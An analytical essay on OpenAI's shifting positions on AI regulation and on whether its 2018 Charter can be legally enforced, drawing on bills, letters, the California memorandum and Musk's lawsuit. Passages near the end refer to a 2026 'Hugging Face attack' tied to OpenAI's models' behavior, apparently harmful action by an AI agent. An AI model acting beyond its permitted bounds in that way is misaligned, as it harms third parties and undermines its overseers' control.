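OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. This is partly reasonable, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and only the employer knows when it is used for screening. But the employer can't inspect the model or fix its flaws, so a law that regulated only customers would miss problems that only OpenAI could solve.

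The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave developers of powerful models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it's hard to know how much OpenAI's paper mattered.

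Perrigo contrasted this lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation. In May 2023 Altman had asked Congress for an agency that could license the most powerful AI systems. The two positions do conflict, but less than they seem to, because OpenAI sent the white paper before it released ChatGPT, and GPT-3 was much weaker than the systems Altman wanted to license. OpenAI also said that European policymakers had asked for its views. Still, OpenAI could have been more helpful. A Commission source said that at the June 2022 meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Altman also told reporters in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, then took it back.

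### From federal rules to voluntary ones

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm, such as an attack on infrastructure, and add safeguards. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers at AI laboratories, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

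OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener on August 21, 2024, to oppose his bill. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely but said the federal government should regulate them. It argued that federal agencies know more about chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that states would compete with them for scarce experts. It also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

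Wiener called the warning about companies leaving a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported, because the bill would cover any company that served Californians, wherever it was based. He also complained that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That slightly overstates the case, since the letter objected to giving state agencies power over national security risks. But Kwon did not object to testing models for dangerous abilities or propose any change that would have made the bill acceptable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

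OpenAI did support some federal action at the time. In the letter, it endorsed a bill in Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a firmer legal basis. Eight days after the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models for testing.

OpenAI's next federal proposal makes its argument against SB 1047 look weaker. On March 13, 2025, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the White House the company's suggestions for a national AI plan (Lehane 2025). He asked for a partnership in which companies would work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participants would get protection from liability and from state rules on the safety of frontier models, and he cited SB 1047 as an example. He counted 781 state AI bills that year and warned that China would gain if American companies had to comply with them.

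Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Lehane offering the same trade in an interview, with the AI Safety Institute as the companies' main contact. The proposal has some merit because federal testers can use classified intelligence that no state has, and a company that would lose its legal protection by leaving the arrangement has a reason to keep cooperating.

OpenAI had told California that frontier models needed federal regulation, but it then asked Washington for a voluntary program. Developers that joined would have been exempt from the states' safety rules without facing binding federal ones. OpenAI also adjusted to the new administration. In 2024 it praised President Biden's "landmark" executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order and signaled a hands-off approach, and OpenAI's 2025 submission opened with a quotation from the order that replaced it.

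OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. It required developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. It also protected employees who reported certain risks. Wiener's office said the bill turned voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies had made into law.

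In an August 11 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter doesn't name SB 53. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and warned of a "patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

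A company shouldn't have to write the same safety report three times, and Lehane was right that federal testers can do work that a state can't. But his proposal would have suited OpenAI well. OpenAI already had a federal testing agreement and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code, so it would have qualified immediately. A voluntary agreement to test models for national security risks is also a poor substitute for a legal duty to report accidents. Lehane told Newsom that OpenAI was "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity", less than three months before the recapitalization.

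Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, which made California the first state to regulate frontier developers directly, according to Latham & Watkins (2025). Legislators had already weakened the bill by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. An analysis for the California State Assembly says they did this "to address opposition concerns" but doesn't say whose concerns those were.

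In June 2026, OpenAI included New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, in a list of state laws it supported. New York had already enacted it, so the endorsement is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have backed the bill while legislators could still change or drop it.

### The subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticized it, according to NBC News. Subpoenas are legal demands for documents or testimony, and companies often send them to outsiders during a lawsuit.

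One of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Encode, a small group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 and worked on SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for that. Encode said it had received no money from Musk. OpenAI's question was legitimate because a rival's secret funding of a campaign against the company would have been relevant to the case.

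Calvin pointed out that OpenAI had separately subpoenaed Encode about its funding and any contact with Musk, and said this might have been reasonable if OpenAI had stopped there. But OpenAI also demanded his conversations with legislators about a safety bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that the affair didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

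OpenAI's treatment of Encode is the worst part of its record on cooperation. Encode is a small policy group, the kind of institution OpenAI promised to work with, yet OpenAI demanded its private messages when it could have asked only about Musk. Such a demand makes legislators and former employees less willing to talk to the group, even if Encode never hands over any documents.

### Leading the Future and federal lobbying

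In August 2025, AI executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The network also included nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, and its backers hoped to raise $100 million, according to the Brennan Center.

Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. In 2025 the network spent $10 million on a campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. It later spent millions against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

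Early in 2026, Lehane told staff that OpenAI wouldn't fund super PACs because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, said that the company had not donated to super PACs or candidates and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations".

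The Charter binds OpenAI, and Brockman is free to spend his own money on politics. Nobody has produced a record of a company donation. But OpenAI and the network were less separate than the June statement suggests. OpenAI confirms that Lehane advised the people who set up the network, although it says he has no current role. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked one of the network's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

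Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's advocacy group, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI funded it. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, its president. If so, he was wrong about the source of the money, and his mistake would suggest that even the network's own staff find it hard to distinguish the company from its president.

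Some OpenAI employees were also unhappy about the super PAC and raised it with Lehane at a tense meeting in May. Shortly afterwards, in its June statement, OpenAI condemned "astroturfing" (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one). Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

OpenAI's own spending on federal lobbying is small compared with the Brockmans' donation. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists expenses of $890,000 for the last three months of 2025, about one twenty-eighth of that donation. Its earlier filings show $260,000 for all of 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024.

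The report names four lobbyists who contacted Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments about AI, copyright, cybersecurity and other subjects. It doesn't cover lobbying in California or Brussels. It also doesn't give the positions OpenAI took, so readers can't use it to check whether the lobbyists' private requests matched the company's public ones.

### Testing agreements and the turn of 2026

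OpenAI's cooperation with government scientists is the best part of its record. It was among the first companies to sign voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, and with Britain's AI Security Institute. The results include two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI had missed. But this testing requires OpenAI's consent, which a regulator with legal powers would not need. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission served OpenAI and Anthropic with formal demands for documents about their safety incidents on October 14, 2026.

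In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI asked Congress to go beyond voluntary testing and pass a law that would "require CAISI to conduct evaluations of the most capable frontier models", set up a system of independent assessors, and track progress toward AI that improves itself. It backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as models for that law, and said it would support preemption only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place".

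OpenAI's support for SB 315 was a reversal. The company had earlier backed a different Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. It stopped supporting that bill in the weeks after employees said they were disappointed, Transformer reported.

The attack on Hugging Face in July did not trigger any disclosure rule, so in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also asked for shutdown controls and for independent audits, which legislators had cut from the original bill.

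In a letter on August 28, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 1119, a California bill to protect children who use chatbots. Nair (2026) reported that on September 9 OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 again, along with three other bills awaiting Newsom's decision. SB 813 dealt with independent risk assessments, AB 1405 with standards for AI auditors, and AB 1864 with biological threats. OpenAI's support came too late to shape them, but Newsom could still have vetoed them, as he had SB 1047.

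The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. On September 29, OpenAI joined five other companies and President Trump in an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Signing it was consistent with OpenAI's position, since a company can accept weak promises while asking for a strong law, but the accord didn't provide the mandatory rules OpenAI had called for three weeks earlier.

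### Explaining the change

| Date | What OpenAI wanted from Washington | What it wanted from the states |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Federal regulation of frontier models | No SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | Voluntary testing | No frontier safety rules for companies that joined the federal program |
| August 2025 | National standards | Automatic compliance for companies with federal or EU commitments |
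| June 2026 | Mandatory testing of the most capable models | Laws like SB 53, until a federal framework replaces them |
| August and September 2026 | Mandatory national safety rules | A stronger SB 53 and new laws on audits and risk assessments |

OpenAI has consistently preferred national rules to state ones, so it still wants Congress to override the states eventually. But that preference doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted voluntary federal testing in 2025 and compulsory testing in 2026.

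The Hugging Face attack can't explain that change either, because OpenAI published its agenda more than a month before the attack. The attack does explain the August request, in which OpenAI asked for a rule that would have covered its own accident. The Next Web directly linked the request to the attack.

Some of OpenAI's support for California's bills is weaker evidence of a change in its position than it appears. In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI had already accepted that states could pass targeted laws on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and a law on children's chatbots is similarly targeted. O’Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, also cited "the absence of federal action" to justify state action. OpenAI's support for SB 53 and its call for audits of frontier developers are stronger evidence of a change, because in 2024 it had said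 that states should leave frontier models to the federal government.

Another explanation is commercial. Kimura, a critic, told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules on development would create a "moat" around OpenAI, since a large company can afford the extra staff and monitoring more easily than a start-up can. That advantage depends on which companies the rules cover. In 2025 Lehane asked California to exempt smaller developers from burdens that larger ones could bear, and if OpenAI still wants that exemption, the rules would give it little protection from start-ups.

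OpenAI's leaders probably did change their minds about compulsory testing, with some encouragement from their staff. By the spring of 2026, their models were much more dangerous than a year earlier. But they had also seen states pass safety laws despite the industry's objections, which gave them good reason to help write any regulation they expected to face anyway.

OpenAI's response to a bill in Congress that overrode state safety laws but kept federal testing voluntary would distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI asked for a very similar policy in March 2025. If it follows its June 2026 agenda, it should oppose such a bill, even though the bill would free it from SB 53 and impose no new requirements.

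## Can anyone enforce the Charter?

Nobody can sue OpenAI over the Charter alone, which weakens the company's pledge to cooperate and the Charter's other commitments. California's attorney general has the best chance of enforcing the Charter, because OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that its new company would publish it. But a judge might decide that OpenAI promised only to keep the Charter on its website, not to follow it.

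### Three documents with confusing names

OpenAI wrote the 2018 Charter on its own and published it. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC each have a certificate of incorporation, which creates the corporation and sets out the purpose its directors must serve. The California memorandum is an agreement in which the Foundation made promises so that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would not object to the recapitalization.

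The California Attorney General's memorandum uses the word "charter" for both the 2018 statement (the "OpenAI Charter" in paragraph 4) and the company's certificate of incorporation (the "PBC Delaware charter" in paragraph 19).

| Document | Whom it binds | Who can normally sue over it |
|---|---|---|
| The Charter | Nobody, unless another legal document brings it in | Nobody |
| The Foundation's certificate of incorporation | The Foundation and its directors | The attorneys general or a director |
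| The PBC's certificate of incorporation | The company and its directors | Its larger stockholders, including the Foundation |
| The California memorandum | The Foundation | California's attorney general |

The mission is the best-protected part of the Charter, because it is also in the Foundation's certificate, and paragraph 3 of the memorandum requires the PBC to have the same mission. Bonta could go to court over the mission without mentioning the Charter. The memorandum describes his job as including "ensuring compliance with trusts and articles of incorporation", and the Charter is neither. The promises OpenAI added to the mission in the Charter, such as minimizing conflicts of interest and assisting a rival, are hard to enforce.

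The PBC's stockholders have little power to enforce those promises either. Under Delaware law, stockholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. Once a company's shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth is enough. After an IPO, critics could buy enough stock to sue, but they would be suing over the mission in the certificate rather than the Charter.

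### Why the Charter is not a contract

A contract normally requires an agreement in which each side gives or promises something. OpenAI addressed the Charter to everyone and asked for nothing in return, so a person who reads and approves of it has made no bargain with OpenAI.

Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain if somebody reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. Suppose a rival laboratory spent three extra months on safety tests because it trusted OpenAI to stop competing, and OpenAI released its own system first. The rival could show a loss, but it would also have to show that OpenAI's promise was clear and definite. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, so a judge would probably ask why the rival hadn't obtained one.

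OpenAI's staff had more reason than outsiders to treat the Charter as binding, since the company tied their pay to how well they adhered to it. An employee might have been able to sue over a bonus tied to the Charter, but that wouldn't have forced OpenAI to follow it. In April 2025, twelve former employees accused OpenAI of betraying its mission, but they asked only to file a brief in Musk's case. Such a brief can give the judge information, but the people who file it don't become parties and can't ask for a remedy.

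OpenAI's 2019 agreements with investors put the Charter's principles ahead of profit, but they gave the public no right to sue. The recapitalization ended that arrangement, so the promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general are now the Charter's main legal support.

### What Musk claimed

The lawsuit Musk filed in August 2024 came closest to testing in court whether OpenAI must keep its early promises. By January 2026 his main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that one ought to return. He had also claimed that OpenAI broke an unwritten contract with him, but he dropped that claim in October 2025 when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made him choose between it and unjust enrichment.

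A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and intends the recipient to be legally bound to use it that way. The judge's January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, published on FindLaw, illustrates this with a California case. A donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on conditions that included support for basic research. When UCLA didn't hire a qualified person, the donor sued, and the court let the case go ahead despite UCLA's argument that only the attorney general could bring it.

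In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. A plaintiff usually has to show that he is likely to win at trial to get such an order. She called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, which wasn't enough.

### The January 2026 order

OpenAI then asked her to decide the main claims in its favor without a trial, and she refused. OpenAI first argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. That was the rule in an influential 1959 summary of American trust law, but under the 2012 edition donors can sue, and she found that California courts follow the newer version. OpenAI also argued that Musk had lost any right to sue because most of his $38 million went through intermediary funds that legally owned the money before passing it on. She rejected this too, partly because many donors give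 that way and a ruling for OpenAI would make the conditions on their gifts much harder to enforce.

OpenAI's remaining objection to the trust claim was that Musk had given it money for its general purposes, which doesn't create a charitable trust. A gift to a hospital for medical research, by contrast, does. Musk replied that he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and stay a nonprofit. The judge found enough evidence on each side to require a trial.

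The evidence on the fraud claims included Altman's and Brockman's assurances to Musk in late 2017 about staying with the nonprofit. Under California law, a person who makes a promise without intending to keep it has misrepresented a fact. The judge thought Brockman's private notes could support a finding that this had happened.

If Musk had won, the court would not have been enforcing the Charter, because his case rested on older and more private promises. Neither of his two conditions is in the Charter, and its forecast that OpenAI would publish less had arguably contradicted one of those promises.

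The ruling on donors could still matter to a few people who want to enforce the Charter. Someone who gave OpenAI money after April 2018 on the written condition that it follow the Charter would have a better argument than Musk, because the gift's purpose would be easy to identify. To protect charities from endless lawsuits, the law limits these cases to attorneys general, trustees, donors and others with a special interest, so ordinary members of the public still can't sue.

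In FindLaw's text of the order, the judge summarized OpenAI's argument that Musk gave money for its general purposes "consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission". That summary isn't a ruling on the 2018 Charter, and her decision didn't depend on the word "charter". She didn't capitalize or define the word, and it probably means the certificate of incorporation, since Musk had given about $28 million of his $38 million before the Charter existed.

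### The verdict and the promised appeal

The trial ended on May 18, 2026. Nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but she accepted it at once and dismissed his claims. Musk had asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

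Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because he sued in August 2024, the first claim could survive only if the harm came after August 2021, and the second only if it came after August 2022. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a third cut-off date, November 2021, for another claim. The jury found that any harm to Musk had come before these dates.

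The evidence on timing was awkward for Musk. He had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, and he answered neither message. Musk said OpenAI had changed so gradually that he understood what had happened only in 2023, when it announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

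Musk was right when he complained afterwards that nobody had ruled on the merits. The court never decided whether his donations created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI broke one, so the verdict doesn't support his statement that Altman and Brockman had without question enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, also overstated the verdict when he said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. The jury didn't have to decide Musk's motives, because the question before it was when he should have sued.

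Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. International Business Times reported a Ninth Circuit appeal that summer, but it belongs to a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers. If Musk does appeal, he will first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, so a ruling on OpenAI's original promises would be a long way off.

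The deadlines that defeated Musk would not necessarily stop the state, because California law gives the attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable property. Bonta agreed in the memorandum not to object to the recapitalization, provided that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, and under paragraph 28 he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

### What paragraph 4 requires

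The single sentence in paragraph 4 of the memorandum provides that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Read narrowly, this requires OpenAI only to keep the Charter online, but a wider reading would also require OpenAI to follow it.

The grammar favors the narrow reading. "Publish" is the main verb, and the words after "which" describe the document being published. Those words also resemble the line that introduces the Charter on OpenAI's website, so the drafters may have just copied it. The memorandum imposes duties much more directly elsewhere. Paragraph 5, for instance, requires the Foundation's directors to "act in support and furtherance of the Mission". The drafters could easily have written that the PBC will follow the Charter.

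The best argument for the wide reading is that the narrow one makes paragraph 4 nearly pointless. The Charter had been online for seven years, and an attorney general had little reason to negotiate over a web page unless he expected the company to act on it. The words "will use" also refer to the future. Paragraph 4 is one of OpenAI's representations, which, according to the memorandum's introduction, "will be implemented as part of the Recapitalization".

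The two readings lead to different results in some cases and not in others:

| If OpenAI... | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| takes the Charter off its website | Breach | Breach |
| leaves it online but tells staff to ignore it | No breach | Breach |
| works from the 2026 principles instead | No breach | Probably a breach, where they leave out a commitment |
| keeps competing with a rival that meets the Charter's conditions for help | No breach | Breach |

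OpenAI said in June 2026 that the five newer principles guide its work. On the wide reading, this statement is evidence against the company but not proof, because a company can use two sets of principles at once and most of the five are compatible with the Charter.

A judge would more likely adopt the narrow reading of OpenAI's promise. But the second half of the sentence would still matter, because in it OpenAI also told the attorney general what principles its new company would use. Paragraph 28 records that he relied on the representations and that OpenAI had asserted they were true in all material respects. If internal documents showed that OpenAI had decided in October 2025 to stop using the Charter, he could argue that it had misled him. The release of the 2026 principles six months later is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended when it signed.

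### Changing the Charter

OpenAI could also try to change the text. The sentence in paragraph 4 refers to the Charter "as published at" its web address, and the memorandum contains no copy. If OpenAI deleted the stop-and-assist commitment from the page, it could argue that it was still publishing the Charter at that address. The attorney general would have to notice the change before he could object. He would then have the better argument, that the words refer to the document that was there on October 27, 2025, since otherwise OpenAI could replace it with a blank page and still comply.

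Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special rights as a stockholder, or a move of either headquarters out of California. It doesn't require notice of changes to the Charter. Paragraph 7, which lists actions that need the Foundation's written approval, includes amendments to the PBC's corporate governance guidelines but not changes to the Charter. It seems odd to protect those guidelines more carefully than the principles the company is supposed to use for its mission. The most likely explanation is that the lawyers on both sides regarded the Charter as a public statement and the guidelines as rules.

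### Delaware's version

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the recapitalization separately and issued a Statement of No Objection on conditions much like California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release supports the wide reading of the Charter commitment. It lists the PBC's duty to keep the nonprofit's mission and adds that this "will include the PBC using the principles" in the Charter, with no mention of publishing them.

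But a press release is a summary, and the formal statement may be narrower. Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 3 of Delaware's statement and paragraph 4 of California's for a single commitment, which it describes as publishing the Charter. OpenAI could also point to paragraph 25 of the California memorandum, under which no understandings outside the text are binding. If a California judge found paragraph 4 ambiguous, the court might still consider how Delaware described the deal the next day.

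Under Delaware law, the attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the press release identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Jennings, an elected official in a state of about a million people, can therefore act on humanity's behalf against the Foundation. OpenAI didn't mention the attorney general's role when it wrote in 2018 that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. Jennings said that she and Bonta both have an "ongoing duty" to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, especially on safety.

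### What a court could order

Only the attorney general can enforce the memorandum against OpenAI. Under paragraph 23, its terms apply only to the parties, Bonta's office and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco under paragraph 24. OpenAI can't end the agreement alone, because paragraph 27 requires both sides to consent in writing.

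The company that sells ChatGPT is therefore not a party, even though paragraph 4 is about what it will do. If the company ignored the Charter, Bonta would have to take the Foundation to court for failing to make it comply. He could reasonably expect the Foundation to be able to make the company comply, since the Foundation can replace every director of the PBC.

On the narrow reading, a judge could simply order the Foundation to have the page restored. On the wide reading, the judge would have to decide what the Charter's commitments mean. Some are clear enough to enforce in an obvious case. If OpenAI paid an executive to steer contracts to companies he owned, a judge could find that it hadn't worked diligently to minimize conflicts of interest. It is much harder to imagine a judge ordering OpenAI to stop training models because a rival was "value-aligned" and had a 55% chance of building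 AGI within two years.

The memorandum sets no fines. Bonta's strongest threat would be to withdraw his agreement not to object to the recapitalization, on the ground that OpenAI's representations were false. Investors have put $122 billion into the company since the recapitalization, so a court would be very reluctant to undo it. Bonta would more likely use the threat to negotiate a clearer promise.

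Bonta can also press OpenAI in private. Under paragraph 18, senior people at the PBC must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give his office timely information on its progress toward the mission. Bonta could use these meetings to ask whether the company still follows the Charter. The public wouldn't hear the answer, since neither side has disclosed anything about what they discuss.

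### The missing report and the critics' reviews

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission, which gives the public its own source of information. OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025, so the first report was presumably due by late October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. Paragraph 17 does not require the reports to discuss the Charter.

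Not For Private Gain used the occasion to grade OpenAI on 20 commitments in its agreements with the two states.

| Rating in September 2026 | Number of commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Publishing the Charter |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorney general's office |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions |
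| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | The annual report |

The reviewers have campaigned against OpenAI for years, and they include staff of Encode, one of the groups the company subpoenaed. Even so, they found no definite breach. The most common rating, given in eight cases, was "presumed compliant", which mostly reflects how little OpenAI has disclosed. The reviewers saw no sign of a problem in those cases, but often had no way to check.

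The review also shows how much depends on how one reads paragraph 4. In the table of ratings, OpenAI passes because the Charter is still on its website. But according to the body of the review, the agreements require the PBC "to adopt the OpenAI Charter" as its principles. Under that standard, OpenAI could hardly have passed without evidence of how it uses the Charter.

*OpenAI Report Card*, published for the agreement's first anniversary, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Its publishers had written to Bonta in May 2026 that the board's structure lacked enough safeguards for independent oversight. But the website sometimes overstates what OpenAI agreed to. For example, it says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its Safety and Security Committee properly. Paragraph 13 covers the resources the PBC must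 supply but doesn't mention the committee, so the Foundation would first have to ask for them.

The Foundation's view of its own job therefore matters, because it is the only body that could enforce the whole Charter without a lawsuit. It could dismiss PBC directors for any reason it thought sufficient, including ignoring the Charter. At the trial, its chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so it would be unfair to treat this as his full account of the Foundation's role. Still, a foundation that sees itself mainly as a donor is unlikely to fire directors over a statement of principles.

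In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) doubts that legal structure makes much difference. She compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary for-profit company, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a special trust, and concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". That is too sweeping for OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons shortly before its planned release. But she is right that OpenAI's structure hasn't removed the pressure to raise money, and a company under that pressure needs somebody outside it who can hold it to its promises.

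### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Attorney General Bonta has shown he is willing to sue. He opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026. He filed his November lawsuit in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes. According to Sostav, he wants money and an order against the practices he considers illegal.

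However, he doesn't seem to be enforcing the memorandum. The L.A. Times report describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it mentions neither the memorandum nor the Charter. Those claims have practical advantages for him, because he can bring them against the company itself and can prove that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly without proving what its directors were thinking. To show a breach of the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, he would need evidence that they had weighed something else.

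The lawsuit may produce that evidence, because each side will have to hand over documents. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions" about other incidents. If so, that is hard to reconcile with the company's promise in paragraph 18 to keep his office informed.

Others have tried to act without him. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking a court to halt further AI development. They will probably have to explain what right they have to sue, as Musk's lawyers had to in January.

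Bonta's claim about OpenAI's public statements is the part of his case most relevant to the Charter. He accuses the company of misleading consumers and the public, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report. OpenAI has replied that it responded to its models' behavior thoroughly and openly. If a court agreed with Bonta, he could try the same argument on the Charter. He would need to show that OpenAI was telling people it followed principles it had abandoned, and that this was likely to deceive them, but not that the Charter was a contract.

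He would find that easier with some commitments than with others. Few people choose ChatGPT because OpenAI has promised to assist a rival, and courts tend to find that no reasonable customer relies on broad statements of good intentions. A claim about safety research or harmful uses would be stronger, since customers care whether a product is safe.

OpenAI would have trouble protecting itself from such a claim. Paragraph 4 prevents it from taking the Charter down. If it left the text up with a note listing the commitments it no longer follows, readers would know the truth, but OpenAI would contradict what it told the attorney general about the principles its company "will use".
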